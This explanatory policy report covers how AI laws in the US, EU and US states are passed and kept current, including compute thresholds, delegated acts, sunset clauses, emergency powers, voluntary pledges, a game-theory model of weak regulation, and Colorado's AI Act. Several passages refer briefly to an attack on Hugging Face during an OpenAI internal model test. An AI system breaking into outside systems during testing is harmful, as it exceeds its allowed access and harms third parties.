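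**New York.** The legislature passed the RAISE Act in about three months. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Legislators wrote those changes into the act in early 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). WXXI News reported in October that developers would have to register from November 2026, slightly before the other requirements begin. About 18 of the 21 months between the bill's introduction and its effective date fell after the legislature's vote, so passing it twice as fast would have saved only about six weeks.

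Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require AI companies to undergo independent third-party audits of their safety practices. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes it as the third part of what looks like a coordinated set. California requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk, New York adds incident reports and an oversight office, and Illinois adds the audit. Because the three laws share definitions and core obligations, each later state could copy some of its text from an earlier law. That should save drafting time, but it doesn't shorten a governor's review or a phase-in.

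Federal officials can challenge a state law in court after it is signed, and a December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to do so. Colorado rewrote its AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original version, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

### Congress in September 2026

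In September 2026 the AI industry itself put Congress under pressure to act. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordination on the pace of progress. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, an NPR report, describes how industry leaders had issued a series of grim warnings and how leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic had recently backed independent watchdogs for AI development.

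Most members of Congress were due to leave Washington that week until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Some House Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for "decisive congressional action immediately" to protect the public. The next day, Johnson responded to the industry's warnings by saying that companies wanting to slow down were free to do so on their own. He ruled out a moratorium on AI development, saying it would make the United States lose its lead over China.

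The disagreement only partly followed party lines. WYSO reported that Steve Bannon, an adviser to President Trump, and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, both called for restrictions on AI at the same event that week. Republicans had no common position. Democrats seemed ready to wait rather than compromise in September because they expected to control at least one chamber from January.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, and it grew out of a broader draft that the two had circulated earlier (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).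 Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, saw almost no chance of action before the midterms, although a few senators were still trying.

Saxena's count evidently leaves out the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill on electricity costs that the House had passed the day before by 417 votes to 3. The bill would tell state regulators to consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, but would not oblige them to do so. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), written in the Senate's last week before the election, called an electricity-cost measure, presumably this one, "relatively toothless" and the only step on AI that Congress could plausibly take before the election. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in a 57 to 43 vote, three short of the 60 needed to end debate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data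 Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

### What the election changed

Democrats won both chambers, with majorities from January 2027 of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an outlook by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have cared mainly about electricity bills. Voters around the country also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to the same outlook.

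The new majorities make it much easier to get a bill onto the floor, because Democrats will chair every committee and control both calendars, but they make less difference to whether it becomes law. Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China, although Sanders told NPR that the President "changes his mind every day" and might still be persuadable on AI safety. The ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September is the proposal most likely to test whether Trump can be persuaded. Incident reports and audits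 already have some Republican support, and the FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November.

Its two authors now seem to want it passed at different times. Vedomosti, a Russian business newspaper, reports in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that Obernolte and other House Republicans hope to pass the AI bill he co-wrote in the summer, and to do so before the old Congress ends on 3 January. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would survive it, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Republicans lose their majority in January and Trahan's party gains one, so each has reason to prefer a different date.

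The next Congress must also decide which committees will handle AI. Khan and colleagues recommend dedicated AI committees to reduce pigeonholing. Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had declined to rule out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs have been lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. A new panel might not help much if existing committees kept their authority over the same bills, because each bill would then need one more panel's approval. House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. It can help write bills but has no power to advance them.

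### Whether legislatures are slow by nature

Legislatures can move fast after a shock. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, 44 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the President signed it the next day. In Britain, the Coronavirus Bill became law six days after ministers introduced it on 19 March 2020. In both countries, party leaders broadly agreed that the government needed new powers at once, and officials could draw on proposals they had prepared earlier. Critics still cite the PATRIOT Act as an example of what legislators miss when they hurry, and Dickinson and Frazier see the same danger in early AI statutes.

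Congress can also move quickly without a catastrophe. In September 2026, senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which eases federal permits for energy projects. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance it and passed it 62 to 33 later that month. Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026) reports that the House passed it on 1 December and sent it to the President. Opponents complained that the Senate had skipped the usual hearings and markup, and that the AI industry and oil companies wanted the bill through before the new majority arrived. Congress was supposedly out of time for AI safeguards that autumn, yet it passed this major bill in about three months because enough members of both parties wanted it.

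A shock doesn't guarantee a law either. By 1 December, 141 days after the breach at Hugging Face ended, Congress had not enacted any rule for frontier developers in response. Crowell & Moring's list of proposals includes bills to make developers liable for hacking by their AI agents, to require a working shutdown mechanism, and to set security standards for organisations that use agents. The breach caused no deaths and didn't visibly disrupt most people's lives, so members faced less pressure to agree on a bill than they had in 2001.

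In September, another month of session would probably have changed very little, because the Speaker and the Democratic leader disagreed about whether Congress should regulate AI development at all. More time would not have saved the Ratepayer Protection Act as it stood, since the Senate voted on it and its supporters lost. The case is even clearer in Britain, where ministers could have found time for a bill but have evidently chosen not to introduce one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) said in February 2025 that draft UK legislation might exist within a few months, but the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI.

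Time was the constraint in other cases. EU legislators had already agreed on the high-risk rules when they postponed them, and the missing standards would have taken months to write regardless of political will. Time was also short for limiting exports of AI chips to China. After a scandal in November over the links between Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, and China, both Johnson and Jeffries supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year, but supporters had only a few weeks to settle the wording.

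A lack of time and a lack of votes can also make each other worse. Floor time is scarce near the end of a session, so a handful of senators can stop a bill by refusing to let it skip the slow procedure. Party leaders may also say they have run out of time when they don't want to admit that their own members disagree. An advocate can often find out whether time or votes are the problem by asking the committee's staff whether the bill would pass if the chair scheduled a vote next week. If the staff can name the members whose votes are missing, a longer session alone would not have saved the bill. If the bill has the votes, time is the obstacle, because any AI bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will need a new number and a new referral to committee.

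## Ways to keep AI rules up to date after they pass

An AI law describes the technology as its drafters knew it. If correcting that description requires another statute, the correction faces the same committees, possible vetoes and delayed start dates as the original. Legislators can plan for this by letting officials change part of the law, setting dates for its review or expiry, or choosing a trigger for its requirements that will go out of date slowly. Governments can also use orders, codes and pledges instead of a statute.

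### How a fixed compute threshold ages

Compute thresholds, which base legal duties on how much computation a developer used to train a model, probably go out of date faster than any other part of AI law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, treats any such threshold as a compromise between what makes a model worth regulating and what can be measured. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer of a model with these capabilities must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack.

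A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier models doubles about every six months, or grows tenfold in roughly 20 months. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed such thresholds. They projected the world's total computing power for AI and assumed that developers would use 30 to 40 percent of it to train models for release. They then divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times. Their median forecast for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP.

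| End of year | Total above 10^25 | Added that year | Total above 10^26 | Released that year within a factor of ten of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 32 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 40 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 48 | 81 | 15 |

Each yearly addition is the difference between one median and the next, and the range around the last total is wide, from 103 to 306. Even so, the table shows that a single correction would delay the growth in covered models by only about two years. Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, would cut the 2026 total from 77 to 24, but by the end of 2028 the higher threshold would cover 81 models.

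Outsiders can't check these totals well. Kumar and Manning cite a count by Epoch AI of about 30 models above 10^25 in April 2025. CSIS, also using Epoch's data, gives about 18 in May 2026, three of them above 10^26. The later count is presumably lower because it includes different models, and because many developers don't publish their training compute. Regulators can't check the totals much better, since the EU, US and UK regimes have all relied on figures that companies report themselves, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

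A threshold could instead move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning suggest that every three months a regulator could cover any new model within a factor of ten of the largest one in existence. The number of covered models then stays at 14 to 16 a year, so an agency can plan its staffing. But a model dangerous enough to need testing in 2026 might escape testing in 2028 merely because other companies had trained bigger ones. A moving threshold therefore suits a rule meant to keep watch on the newest models much better than one meant to address a danger that begins at a certain level of ability.

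Meanwhile, capable models can stay below the threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. They can also distil a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the smaller model inherits much of the original's behaviour at a fraction of the cost.

Developers can also shift computation from training to use. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before answering and does better when given more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that a much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell short of the 10^26 operations that SB 1047 would have required. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes a hypothetical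 ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once, but only 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold, in a model that reasons for longer or samples many answers. Ansari also found that none of the EU, US and UK thresholds took account of computation during use.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes including inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs, in any measure of what the model can do. This would be awkward in law because the customer often decides how long a model runs, so the developer has no single figure to report on release day. Training compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute used to generate artificial training data, or count a failed run twice after restarting it. If two states answered differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the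 other.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) treats compute thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine. Most defenders of the thresholds don't claim that they measure danger. A first filter can be useful even if it flags some safe models and misses some dangerous ones, provided that someone corrects it before the errors accumulate.

### Delegated rules

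In the EU, Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers the AI Act gives it. According to the EU AI Act's *Chapter XI*, the Commission first consults experts from each member state, then adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 97*, a law firm's copy of the provision, gives those two bodies three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The wait after adoption is therefore at most six months, during which frontier training compute doubles about once. The AI Act itself took 37 months to pass.

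The Commission has been slow to use this power. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments that September on plans for an update. If it had adopted a new figure then, the change could have applied by March 2026 at the latest. But in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although experts and national governments had urged one (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Ansari still lists the threshold as 10^25 in September 2026.

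The words "when necessary" are a large part of the problem because they let the Commission decide when a change is necessary. The choice of number is also political. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a statement in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for 10^26. Any new figure would disappoint somebody, and keeping the old one requires no decision. The amended EU AI Act does set a deadline for a different set of delegated acts, requiring the Commission to adopt those on overlaps with product-safety law by 2 August 2027.

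Two other provisions reduce the harm from an outdated threshold. A developer above the threshold can try to show that its model lacks the capabilities that would make it a systemic risk, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains. For a capable model below the threshold, the Commission can impose the same duties by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, cited advice from this panel of 60 experts when defending the Act's ability to keep pace, according to an October 2026 report by the Arabic news site Arab48. Deciding model by model works for a handful of exceptions but would take a lot of staff for dozens.

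An American agency would have less freedom to revise a definition. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* identifies two obstacles in court rulings. Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but since 2024 they have interpreted such statutes themselves. Under the major questions doctrine, they also expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. A federal AI law would therefore have to say plainly that the agency may change the threshold, and should preferably say by how much.

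California considered a weaker measure in an early text of SB 53. It would have required the Attorney General to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk, but barred him from extending the law to them without a new statute. According to CSIS, legislators dropped this provision.

### Reviews and expiry dates

Planned adaptation means writing reviews of a law into the law, so that they happen on a schedule without anyone having to campaign for them. *Position* recommends this approach for AI safety law. California's SB 53 has a modest version, in which the state reassesses the law's definitions every year but only the legislature can change them. If a review recommended a higher threshold one January, legislators could pass a bill by September and the change could take effect the following January. The process would take at least a year, and the bill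 could stall.

A review with no consequence attached tends to produce only a report. Legislators could fix this by adapting the EU procedure so that the reviewer's recommendation takes effect after a few months unless the legislature votes against it. Opponents of the change would then have to win a vote instead of waiting for the bill to die in committee.

Another kind of planned adaptation keeps the legal duty the same but requires the company to revise how it complies. Most of the frontier AI laws and bills that CSIS compared require developers to review their safety frameworks, usually at least once a year. These reviews can keep up with new models because legislators don't have to act, but the company is largely writing its own standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complains that no existing or proposed law requires a developer's safety practices to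 be adequate to the risks.

A sunset clause is more drastic because it ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Frazier argues in *We need to address the 'pacing problem'* that expiry dates would make Congress more willing to try new ideas and to check whether they worked. Expiry dates also address the worry about inertia that he and Dickinson raised.

The drawback of a sunset clause is that the law ends if legislators do nothing. Renewal in the US Senate would usually need 60 votes, so 41 senators could end a safety law that most senators supported. Companies that expect the law to lapse also have less reason to spend money on complying with it. An expiry date doesn't guarantee a careful review either. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, and a few months after that date it made 14 of them permanent. A sunset clause seems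 best suited to an experiment whose loss would do little harm, such as a trial reporting scheme, and badly suited to protection against a danger that is expected to grow.

### Triggers that don't depend on compute

A capability trigger imposes a duty when tests show that a model can do a particular thing, such as break into a defended network without human help. It doesn't need updating when developers change their training methods, and it takes effect as soon as the test result is in. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, write a capability-based definition and revise it regularly. The EU Act already does this in part, because it regulates capability and uses compute only as grounds for presuming it.

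When a duty depends on a model's capabilities, somebody has to test the model before anyone knows whether the duty applies. This is why *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute and capability thresholds can't replace each other. A legislator can use compute to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide which safeguards they need.

Tests also become outdated, as METR's task set did, so lawmakers would soon have to replace any specific test they named in a law. A test's result depends on how much computation the tester allows the model and how hard the tester tries to draw out the ability, and a developer that wants to avoid the duty has little reason to try hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous. They think a frontier law should, at least for now, mainly gather evidence before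 the danger is clear, and a trigger that requires proof would take effect too late for that.

They propose regulating the developer instead of the model. The duties would apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research or compute passed a set amount. They would cover the company's conduct as a whole, including how it guards its algorithms and watches for sabotage by its staff. Ball, who later joined the White House science office, makes the same case in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), writing that the corporate entity is "unlikely to go out of fashion so rapidly".

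A developer-based rule would have covered o1-mini no matter how little compute OpenAI had used to train it. It can also cover a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI did in the test behind the Hugging Face breach. This looks like the best way so far to keep rules from going out of date, because new frontier developers appear much less often than new models.

Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the expensive ones, and a spending trigger would still miss a small company that built one. Spending thresholds also go out of date, though more slowly, and a developer could split its budget among subsidiaries unless the statute counted their spending together.

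Existing laws mostly combine the two approaches. SB 53 applies its strictest duties to developers that have at least $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Because a company must meet both conditions, the law has every weakness of the compute threshold. CSIS finds that only xAI and OpenAI would qualify on Epoch's public estimates. A pending Michigan bill uses money alone. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent over $100 million on models in the previous 12 months. This looks like an attempt to cover cheap but capable models such as DeepSeek's R1.

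### Standby emergency powers

Legislators can also give officials powers in advance, to use only when something goes wrong. The law then doesn't have to predict the technology, and officials can act in days or weeks. The European Commission has held such powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 and can restrict access to them, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Commission's first binding requests for information to 29 August. If a company's answers are insufficient, the Commission can test the model itself.

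Twenty-seven days is fast for a regulator, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. A standby power can stop a harm from recurring or spreading, but it is much less likely to stop the first case. It is also nearly useless once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because anyone can keep a copy.

The United States has used older powers in this way. According to CSIS, the government issued an export-control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, the government can act as fast as campaigners ask, but developers don't know what criteria they must meet, and the public can't tell whether safety is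 the reason.

The most drastic standby measure is a forced shutdown. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully. This was one of its most disputed provisions, and the later state bills that CSIS examined leave it out. The idea appears elsewhere, for example in a proposed UK amendment on emergency shutdown powers. Any such proposal should specify what event triggers the power, who decides, when the order expires and which court can review it. Otherwise, officials may be too unsure of their authority to act in a real emergency, or may use the power for something else.

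### Orders, codes and pledges

A President can issue an executive order within weeks because it needs no vote in Congress. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House began to consider reviewing such models before release, and it issued an order in June. By then, CSIS reports, the plan had become a voluntary framework in which companies may give the government early access.

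Executive orders can also be revoked quickly. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report on models above 10^26 operations, a threshold set well ahead of the technology, as people worried about pacing recommend. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the month before the release of Grok 3, which by Maldonado's account was the first model known to have passed the threshold.

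Codes of practice take longer but can last, especially when a statute backs them. The EU's code for general-purpose models appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. Independent experts drafted it, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The code makes vague legal duties more specific. For instance, the Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and the code sets deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to someone's health or property. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to prove by other means that it complies.

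Most soft law has no such backing. Gary Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled a database of 634 soft-law programmes on AI, which Marchant drew on in an article for the Carnegie Council. In a review that predates ChatGPT, they checked each programme against more than 100 criteria and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they delivered what they promised. Outsiders therefore usually had no way to find out whether those programmes had delivered, though companies can keep promises that nobody enforces.

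Marchant still favours soft law, because he thinks waiting for legislation is worse. He found that soft law programmes did better when people regarded them as legitimate and when somebody could enforce them indirectly. In stem cell research, for example, scientists follow the agreed standards because the leading journals refuse papers from those who haven't. He warned that AI would be harder, because some guidelines would ask companies to give up profits.

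The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a good test of these criteria. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The external auditor is a safeguard that most of Marchant's programmes lacked. But Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, and no court can enforce it. Its effect will depend on whether anyone outside the company sees the audits, and on whether the company loses something after a bad one, such as a government contract or its insurance.

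AI companies can weaken their safety pledges when competition tightens. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In the version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it dropped that promise and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But the pledge was useful to outsiders because it was supposed to hold even when keeping it hurt the company, and Anthropic could rewrite it without anyone's permission. ARI says that all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this.

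A pledge by one company is weakest when pausing would put it behind its rivals, and a rule that also binds those rivals removes that reason to back out. In his September essay, Amodei also asked for an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had put much of what Amodei proposed into law in August 2025.

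A self-regulatory organisation is a middle option between voluntary pledges and legislation. The industry writes the rules, but they bind every member with the force of law, and members can appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. American stockbrokers have worked under such a body for decades, and an article in Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering one for AI. It could revise its rules faster than Congress could amend a law, and it would have expertise that agencies lack. Critics usually object that the industry would capture it. The article's proposed safeguards are the design of the organisation's board and oversight by the supervising agency. These would work only if the agency understood frontier models well enough to overrule the companies that build them.

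### Legal certainty and democratic control

The main objection to these flexible powers is that they let the law change without a vote by elected representatives and leave companies unsure what it will require. A developer planning a training run a year or more ahead can't know which duties its model will carry if officials can move the threshold in the meantime. EU legislators took this uncertainty seriously when they postponed the high-risk rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new start dates are fixed and don't depend on when the missing technical standards appear. Companies can plan around these dates, but if the standards are late again, either the duties will start without them or legislators will have to pass another law.

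A fixed rule can also create uncertainty, because what it covers changes over time. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, the EU threshold will go from covering 23 models to 165 in four years without anyone deciding that it should. A small company that is exempt today may end up with the duties of a frontier developer because computing became cheaper. Companies would probably find it easier to plan for a scheduled revision with six months' notice than for that drift or a sudden correction.

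The EU procedure gives more democratic control than critics sometimes suggest, though less than a vote on a bill. Under *Recital 173* of the EU AI Act, the Parliament and the Council receive every document when the national experts do, and their own experts can attend the preparatory meetings. They can block a delegated act or take back the power to make such acts, but they can't amend a delegated act, and it passes if they do nothing. Blocking one takes a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council.

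The strength of the objection to delegation depends on what the legislature delegates. Raising the EU's compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 adjusts how a rule works, and elected members can reasonably leave that to officials who publish their reasons. Deciding which harms justify stopping a company from releasing a model is a choice about the law's purpose, and a statute that leaves it open delegates too much. The objection is much stronger against release decisions based on unpublished criteria.

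## How to tell whether a proposed AI law would backfire

A law that officials can easily revise may still worsen the problem it targets. Lawyers and economists have described several ways this happens in other industries. For AI, the evidence is mostly argument and analogy, because few AI statutes have been in force long enough to measure their effects. But readers of a bill can check whether it has the features that made other laws fail.

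### Costs, escape routes and paperwork

Some compliance costs are much the same for large and small companies. Dickinson and Frazier give the example of environmental impact statements, which US law requires for many federal projects. These may cost $250,000 to $2 million each on average. If an AI safety audit cost $1 million, it would take 0.2 percent of yearly revenue from a company earning $500 million and 20 percent from one earning $5 million. The larger company might even welcome the rule. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists entrenched incumbents among the known risks of regulation and cites the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the regulated firms because each has more at stake than any single consumer.

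The usual remedy is to scale the duties to the company. The FRONTIER Act does this, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The drawback, which Newsom raised about SB 1047, is that a small developer could also build something dangerous.

If a duty depends on where a developer trains its model, the developer can also avoid it by training in another country. A duty that depends on where the company sells is harder to escape, because leaving means losing customers there. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with the EU's data protection law. Carvão and colleagues add that firms may redesign their products around a rule in ways that keep the risk and make it harder to see.

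Dickinson and Frazier see a danger in that reach, because one large market's mistake can spread to all the others. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, and manufacturers across the country added flame retardants that may be toxic. Legislators therefore need to draft a law more carefully when companies can't escape it. A duty that starts only at the point of sale also doesn't cover harm during internal testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

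A third failure is paperwork that nobody can judge. If a law requires audits and disclosures but doesn't pay for experts to assess them, companies file documents and the public wrongly assumes that someone is checking them. Dickinson and Frazier suggest that this has happened with environmental impact statements. Government auditors found little information on the costs or benefits of those statements.

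Early rules can become hard to remove because companies reorganise around them and hire compliance staff who have an interest in keeping them. Broad wording helps a law cover new technology less than drafters hope. The US Copyright Act of 1976 covers works in any medium "now known or later developed", yet courts have struggled to apply it to works that people make with AI.

### Why a weak rule on the wrong company can lower safety

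A law can also put its duties on the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how this could make products less safe than they would be with no law. In the paper's game, a generalist company builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist company adapts it for one use, such as screening patients. Safety is a single number that starts at zero, and each company can raise it but not lower it.

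The game runs in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model and chooses how safe to make it.
4. The specialist chooses how much safety to add. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

In the simplest example, revenue equals the safety of the finished product, because customers pay more for a safer one. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the generalist brings safety to β₀, the specialist raises it to β₁, and the generalist's share of revenue is δ, then the generalist's profit is δβ₁ − β₀² and the specialist's is (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)². Two companies can share the work for less than one would spend doing it all, since one company adding 0.5 spends 0.25, while two companies adding 0.25 each spend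 0.125 in total.

These are the outcomes when the companies split revenue equally, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Rule | Safety after the generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist must reach 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
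| Generalist must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Generalist must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, each company adds 0.25 and stops, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Suppose the law requires only the specialist to reach 0.49. If the generalist does nothing, the specialist has to add all 0.49. That costs 0.240, and its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it makes a tiny profit and complies. The generalist spends nothing and earns 0.245, more than it made before the law. The product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the law, at 0.49 instead of 0.50.

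With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires, and lower minimums within that range reduce safety more. A minimum of 0.40, for example, reduces it by a fifth. Below 0.375, the generalist earns more by investing as before, so the law changes nothing. At 0.50 or above, the law can't backfire, because it requires at least as much safety as the companies would have supplied without it.

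Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum backfires in every version of this simple game in which both companies receive part of the revenue. The range of harmful minimums widens as the generalist's share grows. The companies can also bargain over the split after the regulator announces the rule. They do so in the paper's version of the 0.49 example, where the generalist ends up with 88 percent of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit, but the final safety is still 0.49.

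Rules on both companies can do much better. With minimums of 0.50 for the generalist and 1.00 for the specialist, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would with no law. They could have agreed to these levels themselves, but neither could have relied on the agreement. Once the generalist had delivered 0.50, the specialist would earn 0.313 by adding only 0.25, but 0.250 by keeping its promise. The generalist would be left with 0.125, less than if it had never made the deal. The law makes the promise believable, and the researchers suggest this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation. They found both effects again in 49,686 simulated games in which companies also invested in performance.

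The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Customers in the model pay for safety, so companies supply some without a law. If customers can't tell how safe a product is, there may be little safety for a weak rule to reduce. The specialist can also do the safety work that the generalist skipped, which is plausible for a medical chatbot's answers but much less so for an AI model's ability to break into computer networks. If the specialist couldn't do that work, it would reject an unsafe AI model, and the generalist would have to do the work to keep its customer. The model also has only one generalist, so the specialist can't switch to a safer supplier, and its regulator measures safety perfectly and punishes every breach.

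The paper uses no data from real companies. It shows that a minimum requirement can do harm, but not that legislators are likely to choose one that does. It is most useful as a warning about bills that regulate only the companies using an AI model and require less than the industry already does. It does not support the broader claim that a weak law is always worse than none.

### Colorado's AI Act

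Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024 and replaced it two years later without ever applying it. The original law covered "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. It required risk management programmes, impact assessments and protection against discrimination by algorithms, according to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026). These duties applied to both developers and deployers, the businesses that use the systems.

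Governor Jared Polis said he had reservations when he signed the act, and he asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. In August 2025 they delayed its start from February 2026 to the end of June. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 189, which repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower law. The new law applies mostly to deployers, who must disclose their use of AI and let people ask for a human to review important decisions. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

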